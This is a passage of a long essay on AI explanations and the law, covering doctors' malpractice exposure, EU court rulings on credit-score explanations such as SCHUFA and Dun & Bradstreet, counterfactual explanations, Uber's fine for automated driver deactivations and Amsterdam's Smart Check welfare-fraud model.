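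Neither experiment varied whether the AI gave reasons for its output. The error rates come closest to an explanation, because they are the kind of general information about testing that the FDA wants developers to give doctors. In the brain-bleed story, support for the patient fell from 73% to 49% when jurors learned how often the alarms were false. The change in the cancer story was too small to be significant. Jurors can evidently accept that a doctor had good reason to ignore an alarm if someone tells them the reason.

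An explanation of the AI's recommendation for a particular patient could help or harm the doctor in court. Suppose the AI flags a brain bleed and the radiologist dismisses the alarm. If the heatmap marked the exact site of the bleed, the patient's lawyer will show it to the jury. If it marked the edge of the skull, the radiologist can say that the alarm looked like a malfunction. If a doctor follows a mistaken recommendation, a plausible explanation might excuse the doctor, while an obviously absurd one would make the decision look careless. An explanation that quotes a clinical guideline might also make unusual advice look like standard care, and whether advice was standard mattered to participants in the drug-dose study.

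These inferences come from studies in which people judged short written scenarios alone and online. In a real trial, which most malpractice suits never reach, jurors discuss the case with each other and hear expert witnesses testify about what a competent doctor would have done.

### The nearest human

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone comes from accidents in aviation and nuclear power. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators relied on the panel and received much of the blame.

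Doctors who receive a misleading explanation are in a similar position to those operators, though with more control. They can examine the patient again, order another test or ignore the software. But they did not choose the training data or the form of the explanation, and often did not choose the product.

Hindsight adds to the problem. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which a doctor misses a cancer after an AI system finds nothing. A review concludes that the doctor would have seen the cancer without the AI. The hospital reprimands the doctor for deferring to a machine, because doctors have an ethical duty to make the final judgment themselves. The patient then sues, and the reprimand helps bring about a quick settlement.

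Lehner and Yeo illustrate the effect with invented numbers. Among 1,000 patients, the AI leads doctors to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. Hospitals investigate missed cancers but have little reason to investigate correct diagnoses, so reviewers trace 8 of the 10 misses to the AI and almost none of the 25 successes. In this example, the AI more than doubles the value of the clinic's diagnoses, but the clinic would be better off without it once the cost of the 8 traced misses is included.

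Keeping the AI's explanation on file probably increases hindsight bias when a doctor's decision is reviewed. A reviewer who knows that the patient had no pneumonia will see a heatmap highlighting the collar bones and wonder how anyone could have followed the model. But in Jabbour's 2023 study, clinicians who did not know the diagnosis got little or no benefit from such heatmaps.

That finding also poses a problem for Baum and colleagues' condition that a responsible person must be in a position to know what they are doing. The doctor with the heatmap met this condition in one sense, because the decisive clue was on the screen. But if hundreds of trained clinicians generally fail to use a clue, having it on the screen is a poor reason to blame any one of them. Malpractice law offers some support for this view, since it compares doctors with reasonably competent colleagues. An expert witness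 could cite the experiment to show that such colleagues miss the same clue.

In response, developers could cite the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which American courts generally allow a drug or device manufacturer to meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. They could argue that a detailed explanation is such a warning, and that a doctor who read it accepted the remaining risk. Courts have not settled how far the doctrine extends to AI software. The argument would be weak if the explanation misdescribed what the model computed, because the doctor would have received the wrong warning.

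### Explanations as evidence for the doctor

Explanations can also protect doctors. A doctor who overrides a system without knowing its reasons can say only that the recommendation seemed wrong. With an explanation, the doctor can write in the record that the cited guideline covers a different disease, or that the program left out a recent test. Physicians in the skin-disease study who found no support in the sources had this kind of reason, and when their own answer was right and the system's was wrong, nearly all of them kept their own. Such a reason can also be mistaken. When their own answer was wrong and the system's was correct, these physicians rejected the system's answer in 33 of 50 cases. A note made at the time is a good defence against hindsight, because it shows what the doctor could see before the outcome was known.

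If a patient has been harmed, an explanation can help show that the tool was at fault. Heatmaps that repeatedly highlight bones in elderly patients are evidence that a pneumonia detector was partly measuring age. A single doctor would be unlikely to notice the pattern, but a lawyer with a hospital's records for a few hundred patients could. The FDA's list of what a doctor needs to review a recommendation could serve a similar purpose. If a developer sold its program as exempt but never disclosed the inputs, the doctor can argue that independent review was impossible.

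Mansi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information that doctors need for such disputes. Legally informative information tells them about the law, for example that doctors who make the final decision using a system their own hospital built are fully liable for any resulting harm. Legally actionable information can serve as evidence later, as a doctor's notes do in a malpractice suit. Explanation tools usually aren't designed to provide either kind. They describe the model, so doctors have to guess which parts of the description will matter in court.

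More legal information might not improve care. Doctors who fear lawsuits already order more tests and refer more patients to specialists, which raises costs but does not seem to improve the quality of treatment. A warning about liability beside every recommendation could encourage more of this. It could also push doctors to accept whatever the system recommends, given how the mock jurors treated a radiologist who disagreed with the AI. Information that helps doctors record the reasons for their decisions seems more useful than a reminder that they may be sued.

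Lawyers have different needs, as they want to know what happened inside the system. Mansi and colleagues note that this can require access to proprietary algorithms, models and data, which favours the side that already has it. Access may not be enough. Public defenders who challenged forensic software struggled to build a case even when they had evaluations of its performance, partly because they did not know how the software had been developed and used. In another study, judges did not find counterfactual explanations intuitive. An example of such an explanation is that the model would have diagnosed heart failure if one blood value had been higher. This may be correct, but a court cannot tell from it whether a competent doctor should have doubted the diagnosis.

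To settle that question, a court would need the recommendation and explanation as they appeared on the doctor's screen, the data the system used, the software version, and whatever the doctor wrote in response. How much time the doctor had would also matter, since the FDA accepts that nobody can review the basis of a recommendation in a hurry. Producing the explanation again for the trial is a poor substitute, because the developer may have updated the model and some methods give a different explanation each time they run. The hospital and the developer usually control these records, and either may be a defendant alongside the doctor.

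## Credit scores in European courts: what must be explained, and by whom

People refused credit in Europe have a more direct route to an explanation than patients who have to sue a hospital for its records. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people affected by certain automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the organisation responsible. The regulation does not define "meaningful", so courts have had to, mostly in disputes about credit scores, which one company calculates and another acts on.

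### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator said that CK's credit standing was too poor, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments. An Austrian court later found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment or, at the very least, adequate reasons why it could not.

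That decision was final, but it did not specify what Dun & Bradstreet had to send. CK tried to enforce it, and in February 2022 the Administrative Court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, for guidance. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the customer to understand which of their personal data it used, and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in those data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Merely sending the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

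For the lender with the points rule, though, the algorithm would be an excellent explanation, because applicants could redo the sum. The Court's objection makes more sense for a score that combines hundreds of items, where CK would learn nothing from seeing the full formula. Since the Court rejected only the "mere communication" of an algorithm, a lender with a simple rule could presumably send applicants the rule with a few sentences of guidance.

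The words "actually applied" may matter more than the remark about algorithms. They seem to rule out unfaithful explanations, so a company that relies on a post-hoc method takes a legal risk. By contrast, the remark about counterfactuals is only a suggestion, and it leaves the company free to choose among the correct counterfactuals.

Companies often reply to such requests that the information is a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake.

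This procedure could also help applicants, who cannot test an explanation themselves. A judge or regulator who has both the formula and the letter can compare them, at least with an expert's help. CK would still have to trust the comparison, but it would come from somebody with no interest in the result.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. The court in Vienna therefore had to determine what Dun & Bradstreet was required to tell CK.

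### When the score is the decision

The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, had turned CK down. But the operator could not fully explain why, because it had only Dun & Bradstreet's assessment and did not know how the company had produced it.

Blasek (2025) drew the resulting gap as a diagram for a German legal conference. A bank tells the applicant that the score is too low but cannot explain how it came about. The applicant then asks the credit agency, which replies that it made no decision and sends general information about scoring. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the German website netzpolitik.org, calls this organised irresponsibility. It differs from Matthias's responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough knowledge or control, because here the agency has the knowledge and the bank has the control, and each can say the other is responsible.

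The gap existed because the right to an explanation depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When the bank makes the decision, the agency has none to explain, and the bank's decision may not count as solely automated if an employee is involved.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice closed much of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The agency, which knows how the score works, must then comply with Article 22 and provide the explanation.

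The ruling also made scoring itself legally risky, since Article 22 forbids such decisions unless an exception applies, such as authorisation by national law. PwC Deutschland's *EuGH* (2023) summarises the ruling together with another from the same day, in which the Court objected to how long agencies kept records of debt discharges. This second ruling may have helped some people more than an explanation would, because it removed an old bankruptcy from their files without their having to find out that it had counted against them.

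A credit agency's duties now depend on how its customers use the score. Suppose an agency sends two lenders the same score for the same applicant. One lender's software refuses everyone below a fixed score, while the other's loan officers read the score alongside payslips and often disregard it. The agency owes the applicant an explanation in the first case but probably not in the second. An applicant who sees only a refusal cannot tell which case applies.

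In an Austrian dispute, a mail-order company checked a man's creditworthiness with an external agency in April 2019. The company ran such checks to decide whether a customer could pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad result could lead to an automatic refusal. The man asked the agency for information in April 2021 and complained when he got none. The data-protection authority and then the Federal Administrative Court found in his favour.

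The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, overturned the lower court's decision on 11 June 2026. The lower court had established that scores like this one were a decisive factor for the agency's customers, but not that the mail-order company had made any particular decision about this man, or what effect such a decision had on him. The agency had asked whether it was enough that it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime", and the court held that it was not. The man, who had sent his first email more than five years earlier, therefore had no right to an explanation unless someone could identify the decision that the score had led to.

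### Four claimants against SCHUFA

German courts had to settle the same issue. In September 2026, Janal wrote in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that they had mostly kept their old positions after the European rulings and found new arguments for them. One of those positions dated from January 2014, when the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated SCHUFA's formula as a trade secret.

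In July 2022 SCHUFA told three banks that an applicant was a "very critical risk", with a probability of 1.93% or 3.92% that he would meet his obligations. He argued that these scores were automated decisions. In June 2025 the higher regional court in Nuremberg, OLG Nürnberg (2025), required him to prove this. To do so, he would have needed to know how each bank had used its score, and only the banks knew that.

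The Federal Court of Justice ruled on the issue in four cases from Dresden on 21 October 2026. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the written judgments in detail and translates passages from them. SCHUFA formally won all four cases, but the court's reasons are much less favourable to it. The court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing.

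SCHUFA calculates its scores by comparing a person's data with groups of people who had similar data in the past. If 97 of every 100 such people paid as agreed, for example, the person would get a score of about 97%. In 2023 SCHUFA sent each of the four claimants the data it held on them and a table of the scores it had passed on over the previous year. For each score, the table listed the date, a rating level, the probability of payment and a risk rating for each type of data. The claimants also wanted to know how the procedure behind the table worked (Schebitz 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*).

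The types of data included past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, the length of the credit history and, sometimes, the person's address. A claimant could therefore learn from the table that a short credit history counted as a high risk and past payments as a low one, but not whether the short history had lowered the score by half a point or by thirty points.

According to Rijo, the court held that SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighted those ratings, provided that the score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with the person. SCHUFA cannot refuse by saying in general terms that this would reveal its algorithm. That seems right, because SCHUFA produces six scores for different industries from more than 250 criteria, according to Blasek, and a competitor who learned the weights of half a dozen groups of criteria would still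 be far from knowing the formula. A lender that used only income and tenure would have a better case for secrecy, because its weights are nearly the whole formula.

But weights for whole groups of data may also hide what an applicant most wants to know, so whoever defines the groups influences what the explanation can reveal. SCHUFA's "general data" group combines date of birth, gender and the number of addresses a person has used. A woman who suspects that her gender lowered her score might learn only that general data counted against her, which could equally mean that she had moved house several times.

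The judgments also eased the burden of proof. Rijo reports that the court named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much from consumers. Under the new approach, which Hubrig calls the rule of lightning and thunder, if a lender refuses a contract shortly after receiving a SCHUFA score, courts may presume that the score caused the refusal. SCHUFA must then show otherwise. This would have greatly helped someone in the Nuremberg claimant's position. It would probably not have helped the Austrian who looked into his mail-order purchase, because no refusal had been established.

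Hubrig nevertheless thinks the judgments take the law in a dangerous direction. The Dresden court had required SCHUFA to disclose its weights almost regardless of the circumstances, whereas the Federal Court grants a more detailed explanation only after a score has caused harm. In Hubrig's view, the right should let citizens control the systems that score them, but the judgments reduce it to a way of limiting the harm afterwards.

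The objection is strongest for people planning a large application. Someone who intends to apply for a mortgage next year would like to know now how SCHUFA weighs a new credit card, but must wait for a refusal to find out. The objection also applies to borrowers accepted on worse terms, because a lender that responds to a mediocre score with a higher interest rate may never issue the refusal that would entitle them to an explanation. However, the court was interpreting a right that the GDPR itself ties to automated decisions, and the Austrian court reads it in much the same way.

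Rijo adds that the Federal Court doubted whether the right covers the "base score" at all. SCHUFA calculates this number only for consumers who ask about themselves, so no lender uses it to make decisions. The Nuremberg claimant's base score was 9.91% in April 2023, quite different from the figures the banks had received nine months earlier. Explaining his base score would have explained a number that nobody used against him, although it is the one consumers usually see.

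The Dresden court must now examine each score separately to establish whether it determined an outcome. The claimants must rewrite two requests that the Federal Court found too vague. Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been replacing the disputed model with a new score based on twelve criteria, so the explanation the claimants have sought since 2023 will describe the old model.

### The agency, the lender or the deployer

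Two newer EU laws also require explanations, and each addresses a different party. The table compares them with the GDPR.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | When | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Whoever makes the automated decision, including an agency whose score decides the outcome | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person |
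| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | Checking a borrower's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A decision based on a listed high-risk system has serious effects that the person considers harmful | The role of the system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

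The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that the directive's threshold is much lower than the GDPR's. Automated processing only has to be "involved", so a lender cannot avoid the duty to explain by having an employee sign the decision. The applicant can also express a view and ask a person to review the assessment.

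This is a considerable improvement for a refused borrower, who can go to the lender, the one party the borrower can always identify, and doesn't have to prove that the score was decisive. But a lender that buys its scores may know very little about them. To meet its duty, it will have to get an explanation from the agency, perhaps by requiring one in their contract. The lender then passes on an explanation that it did not write and may be unable to check, much as the doctor does with one from a software company.

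The directive covers credit, so it would probably not have helped CK, who wanted a phone service. It also does not help someone who loses a flat because of a poor score. These people still depend on the GDPR and on what the score decided.

Germany used the law that implements the directive to regulate scoring too. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt such laws, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's committee report of April 2026, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*. The German law adds a section on scoring, 37a, to the country's data-protection act. It took effect on 20 November 2026 and responds to doubts raised by the 2023 SCHUFA ruling. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed the aim of addressing those doubts but objected to a draft that banned the use of address data without exception. Unlike an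 explanation, such a ban protects everyone, including people who never ask why they were refused, though a model may still use other inputs that carry similar information.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), but Górski argues that Article 86 does not cover it, because the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. This argument is convincing for loans, where the directive does provide one, but less convincing for a phone contract that an employee refuses after reading a score. The directive does not cover that contract, and the GDPR's right may not apply because a person made the decision, so Article 86 could apply.

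It would still have to be clear who the deployer is. Article 86 is written for cases where the organisation using the AI system also makes the decision. But a credit agency runs its own model and sells the scores, so a phone company could say that it bought a number and never used an AI system. That would reopen the gap in legal protection that the Court of Justice closed in 2023.

It is also uncertain when the AI Act's right to an explanation starts to apply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the rules on Annex III systems. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a separate chapter on supervision and remedies that was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Until December 2027, a refused applicant would have to argue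 from that earlier date that the right already exists, and a deployer could reply that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until the postponed rules start.

### Errors that a counterfactual can reveal

The Court of Justice suggested that telling people what would have changed the result could make an explanation intelligible. Whether it also helps them challenge the result depends on what went wrong, a question the philosophers Huang and Grote examine in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. In their view, an explanation only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

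Counterfactual explanations are most helpful in cases of discrimination. A statement such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own to demand a review. In other cases, the person needs further evidence. Kyle Behm, an American who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. A counterfactual could have confirmed that he would have got an interview with better test results. But he would still have had to show that his results reflected his illness and that the illness did not affect his work.

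An applicant is unlikely to receive such a counterfactual by chance, because the changes that help people succeed next time rarely involve traits such as race or age. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can serve both purposes. They also argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals an improper reason, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

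Ruling out discrimination is harder than finding it. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept a white man with the same record. Changing one trait at a time would miss this discrimination. With *n* sensitive traits that can each take one other value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 7 for three traits and 1,023 for ten.

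A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, his risk would not be high if he ate meat. For most people this inference is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation gives him grounds to argue that the model is wrong about him, if he knows enough about nutrition and his illness to see the connection.

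Counterfactuals are least efficient at revealing wrong data, although this may be the easiest error to correct. Suppose an applicant to the lender with the points rule earns 30,000 euros and has been in the job for 7 years. The correct score is 60 + 21 = 81, enough for a loan, but a clerk types 1 year instead of 7, so the score falls to 63 and the lender refuses. The applicant would notice that something is wrong if the lender wrote that 6 years and 8 months in the job would have been enough, but not if it wrote that 8,500 euros more income would have been enough.

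The lender would not normally know which of these letters would expose the error. Huang and Grote therefore recommend that institutions show people the data on file and ask whether it is correct. This suggests that the plainest part of the CK ruling, the duty to make clear which personal data the company used, may help more people than the hint about counterfactuals.

DiCE, a common tool for producing counterfactuals, may also give two nearly identical applicants quite different explanations. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the AI Act seems to require. DiCE scored 1 for this kind of stability, but 5 for naming only inputs that affect the result. LIME scored 1 for stability and 2 for naming the right inputs. SHAP did best on both, with 4 for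 stability and 5 for inputs.

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. The researchers had ChatGPT propose scores from the literature and then revised them, and they say the results only compare the methods with each other. Still, DiCE's low stability matters for anyone who wants to treat similar cases alike.

### Letting applicants ask

If no single counterfactual is enough, applicants could try several of their own. Huang and Grote propose that people subject to a decision should be able to query the model a limited number of times. The applicant with 7 years in the job could enter the correct figure and see the result change. Behm could have tested a better personality score, and then a different race. The company would no longer choose which questions to answer, and people could use facts about their lives that the company does not know.

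The number of queries has to be limited because the answers can reveal the model or other people's data. Under the lender's rule, an applicant with 1 year in the job knows that 30 thousand euros is too little, and finds with one query that 46 thousand would be enough. Each further query can halve the range in which the threshold lies, so five more narrow it from 16 thousand euros to 500. About as many again would locate the threshold for tenure. A dozen queries come close to disclosing a rule with two inputs, but would disclose very little of a formula with 250 criteria. A sensible limit would therefore depend on the model, and might need to be strictest for the simple models that are easiest to explain.

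People also have to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare the applicant to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows every fact about their own life but not which one matters. A doctor finds the relevant fact by asking the right questions. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and technical knowledge could do the same for people subject to a decision, for example by noticing that Behm's illness might have affected his test.

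This would be expensive, and Huang and Grote do not say how much expense would be reasonable. It could also benefit well-off applicants most, because they can more easily act on what they learn and adjust their data before applying again. Huang and Grote warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap solution that works without such support. It would also matter a lot who employs the case workers, because a lender's own staff would have the same conflict of interest as the lender has when it writes its letters.

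### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks it would be a mistake for the law to require only an explanation of how a model reached its output. Judges are expected to give reasons that connect the facts with the law and that a higher court could examine, not a record of which neurons fired. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish the context of discovery, in which somebody arrives at a result, from the context of justification, in which they defend it. Górski argues that borrowers need the justification, while tools such as LIME and SHAP describe the discovery.

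The analogy extends to scores that a bank buys. A judge may rely on an expert witness, but cannot justify a judgment by writing only that the expert said so. Górski would likewise expect a bank to set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules, and the steps that lead from them to the refusal. Similarly, under guidelines that European data-protection authorities endorse, a company should explain which categories of data it used, why it considered them relevant, how it built the profile and how it used the profile in the decision.

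Górski supports this with earlier studies, in which lawyers did not know what to make of passages that software had highlighted as important, and tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the arguments they were used to. A rejected borrower will probably understand such explanations no better. Górski calls them a regulatory fiction because they satisfy the law on paper without giving the consumer anything to act on.

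The lender in the example might explain the score by stating that income lowered it by 20 points and tenure by 3. To justify the score, the lender would have to give a reason for counting tenure at all, perhaps that people who had recently changed jobs missed more payments in its past data. Unlike the point values alone, that reason could prompt an applicant who has just returned from caring for a child to object that the pattern comes from people who lost their jobs and doesn't fit someone who took planned leave.

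But justifications carry a risk that Górski says little about. Judges write their own reasons, and a higher court can hold them to what they wrote. If a bank writes a respectable justification for a score that a model produced on other grounds, the borrower can better contest the stated reasons, but those reasons did not produce the score. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of fixed rules to limit errors. But when the language model cited an applicant's debt although religion had changed the outcome, any lawyer would have accepted its reasons as a proper form of justification.

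The Court of Justice guards against this by insisting on the principles "actually applied", so a borrower needs a faithful explanation as well as a justification. The explanation shows whether the lender followed its rule, and the justification shows whether the rule deserves to be followed. Huang and Grote would leave justification mainly to experts and institutions, since an ordinary borrower cannot test whether a model is reliable for the whole population. Górski wants the borrower to receive the justification personally. The two proposals are compatible if an independent body checks the lender's justification once and every refused borrower gets a copy.

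Some of these issues will take courts years to settle. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts what they expect from AI explanations under the GDPR. The researchers say several points need more legal discussion, including how people can contest an explanation itself and how much transparency is enough.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In all these disputes, applicants wanted to know how a system had judged them. The GDPR also limits what a system may decide without human involvement, and a company can violate that limit even if it explains its decisions well. In October 2026 the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported a fine by the Dutch data-protection authority, which handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

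The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and had closed accounts permanently when low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and had told drivers less about them than Article 13 requires. Uber has ended both practices and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

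Article 13 applies when a company collects a person's data, so Uber should have given drivers this information before the software suspended anyone. Uber would have met that duty by telling every driver in advance exactly which ratings would close an account, but it would still have needed a person to make the decision. If a manager had carefully reviewed each closure, Uber would have avoided the ban on fully automated decisions without telling drivers any more about how the software rated them.

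## Amsterdam's explainable welfare-fraud model

In 2023, Amsterdam tested a model on welfare applications. The city wanted to avoid two faults of Uber's software, which had suspended drivers without a human decision and without enough warning of how it worked. It chose a model that people could read, gave it to journalists who asked for it, and had employees check its advice. The city still abandoned the model within the year because it could not show that the model did not discriminate.

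*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is the fullest technical account. It is by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that tested the model over eight months and worked with the Dutch newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review's article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

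Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-benefit fraud after using an algorithm to look for it. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

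### How Smart Check scored an application

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads every welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to choose which applications to investigate instead, so that it would investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. People who receive too much have to pay it back, so the city also hoped that finding errors would keep applicants out of debt. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) puts this aim ahead of catching fraudsters. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people debt collection and save €2.4 million each year.

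Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input. The lender's rule gives 2 points for every thousand euros of income, however high the income already is, so its line for income is straight. An explainable boosting machine can learn a line of any shape, which might rise steeply at first and then level off. With 15 inputs, the basic formula is

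score = σ(*b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)),

where *b* is a starting value, each *f* is the curve for one input, and σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*s*) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. "Boosting" refers to how the computer draws the curves. It makes many small corrections, one input at a time, each aimed at the errors that remain. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs.

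Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which corresponds to a sum above about 0.24. For one made-up applicant, the starting value is −0.4, earlier benefits add 0.5, several registered addresses add 0.3 and low assets subtract 0.1. The sum is 0.3 and the score is 0.57, so the model flags the application. If the addresses had added nothing, the score would have been 0.50 and the model would not have flagged the application. These contributions are exact because the model calculates the score from them, so Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations must be unfaithful somewhere does not apply.

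The model's inputs included earlier applications and benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. Its developers knew that some stand-ins might remain. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) also describes this risk.

The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations. If caseworkers had judged some groups more harshly, the model could learn to do the same, and the city admitted that the label "worth investigating" was open to interpretation. The data were also unrepresentative, since more than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally selected only about 7% of people.

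### Which kind of unfairness to correct

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the ones it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated four fairness measures for this first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
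| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly ("false positive share") | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people not worth investigating ("false positive rate") | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong ("false discovery rate") | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag was more often a mistake when the applicant was Dutch.

The city decided to equalise the false positive share across groups because it reasoned that a needless investigation does harm and every group should bear an equal part of that burden. The handbook supports this way of choosing by advising developers to look for people wrongly selected when a model leads to something unpleasant, such as an investigation, and for people wrongly passed over when it leads to help, such as a subsidy. It also says that no definition of fairness is universally accepted.

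The choice involves a trade-off, because the false positive share equals the share of a group that the model flags multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. For non-Dutch applicants, that is 53.0% × 33.3% = 17.7%. If the city had lowered this figure to the Dutch 13.7% while still flagging 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants, only 25.8% of their flags could have been wrong, compared with 39.6% for Dutch applicants, so the reliability of a flag would have differed by nationality.

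When groups really differ in how often an investigation is warranted, no model that wrongly flags people can close the gaps between groups on every measure of bias. A more accurate model can still shrink several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The figures in the table imply that investigators considered 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, though that difference may partly reflect how the investigators judged applicants.

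By the city's chosen measure, the first model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly selected men 14% more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, who instead wrongly selected women and Dutch nationals more often.

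### Reweighting and the live pilot

The developers corrected the model by changing how much each training case counted. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 people with a non-Western nationality are labelled worth investigating, compared with 40 of 100 people with a Western nationality. In the non-Western group, each labelled person could count as 0.83 of a case and each of the others as 1.25 cases. With these weights swapped for the Western group, both groups would be evenly split. Inputs that merely stand in for nationality would then be less useful for predicting the label. The city's weights went in the same directions as those in the example.

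After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. The developers had not tried to correct anything else, and the bias against men remained. Full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse than before. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city told the public that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

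Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. The handbook acknowledges this problem too. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, so the biases become harder to detect.

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also led to more investigations without being noticeably better at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, a plausible result of training on data where half the cases were suspicious. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but nobody has explained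 why the bias changed direction.

The city's research platform tells a different story. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The platform gives no figures, whereas the journalists worked from results broken down by group, so their account of the performance is better supported. Even so, Lighthouse Reports notes that the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, which prevented a direct comparison. (The Pulitzer Center article describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications alongside it.)

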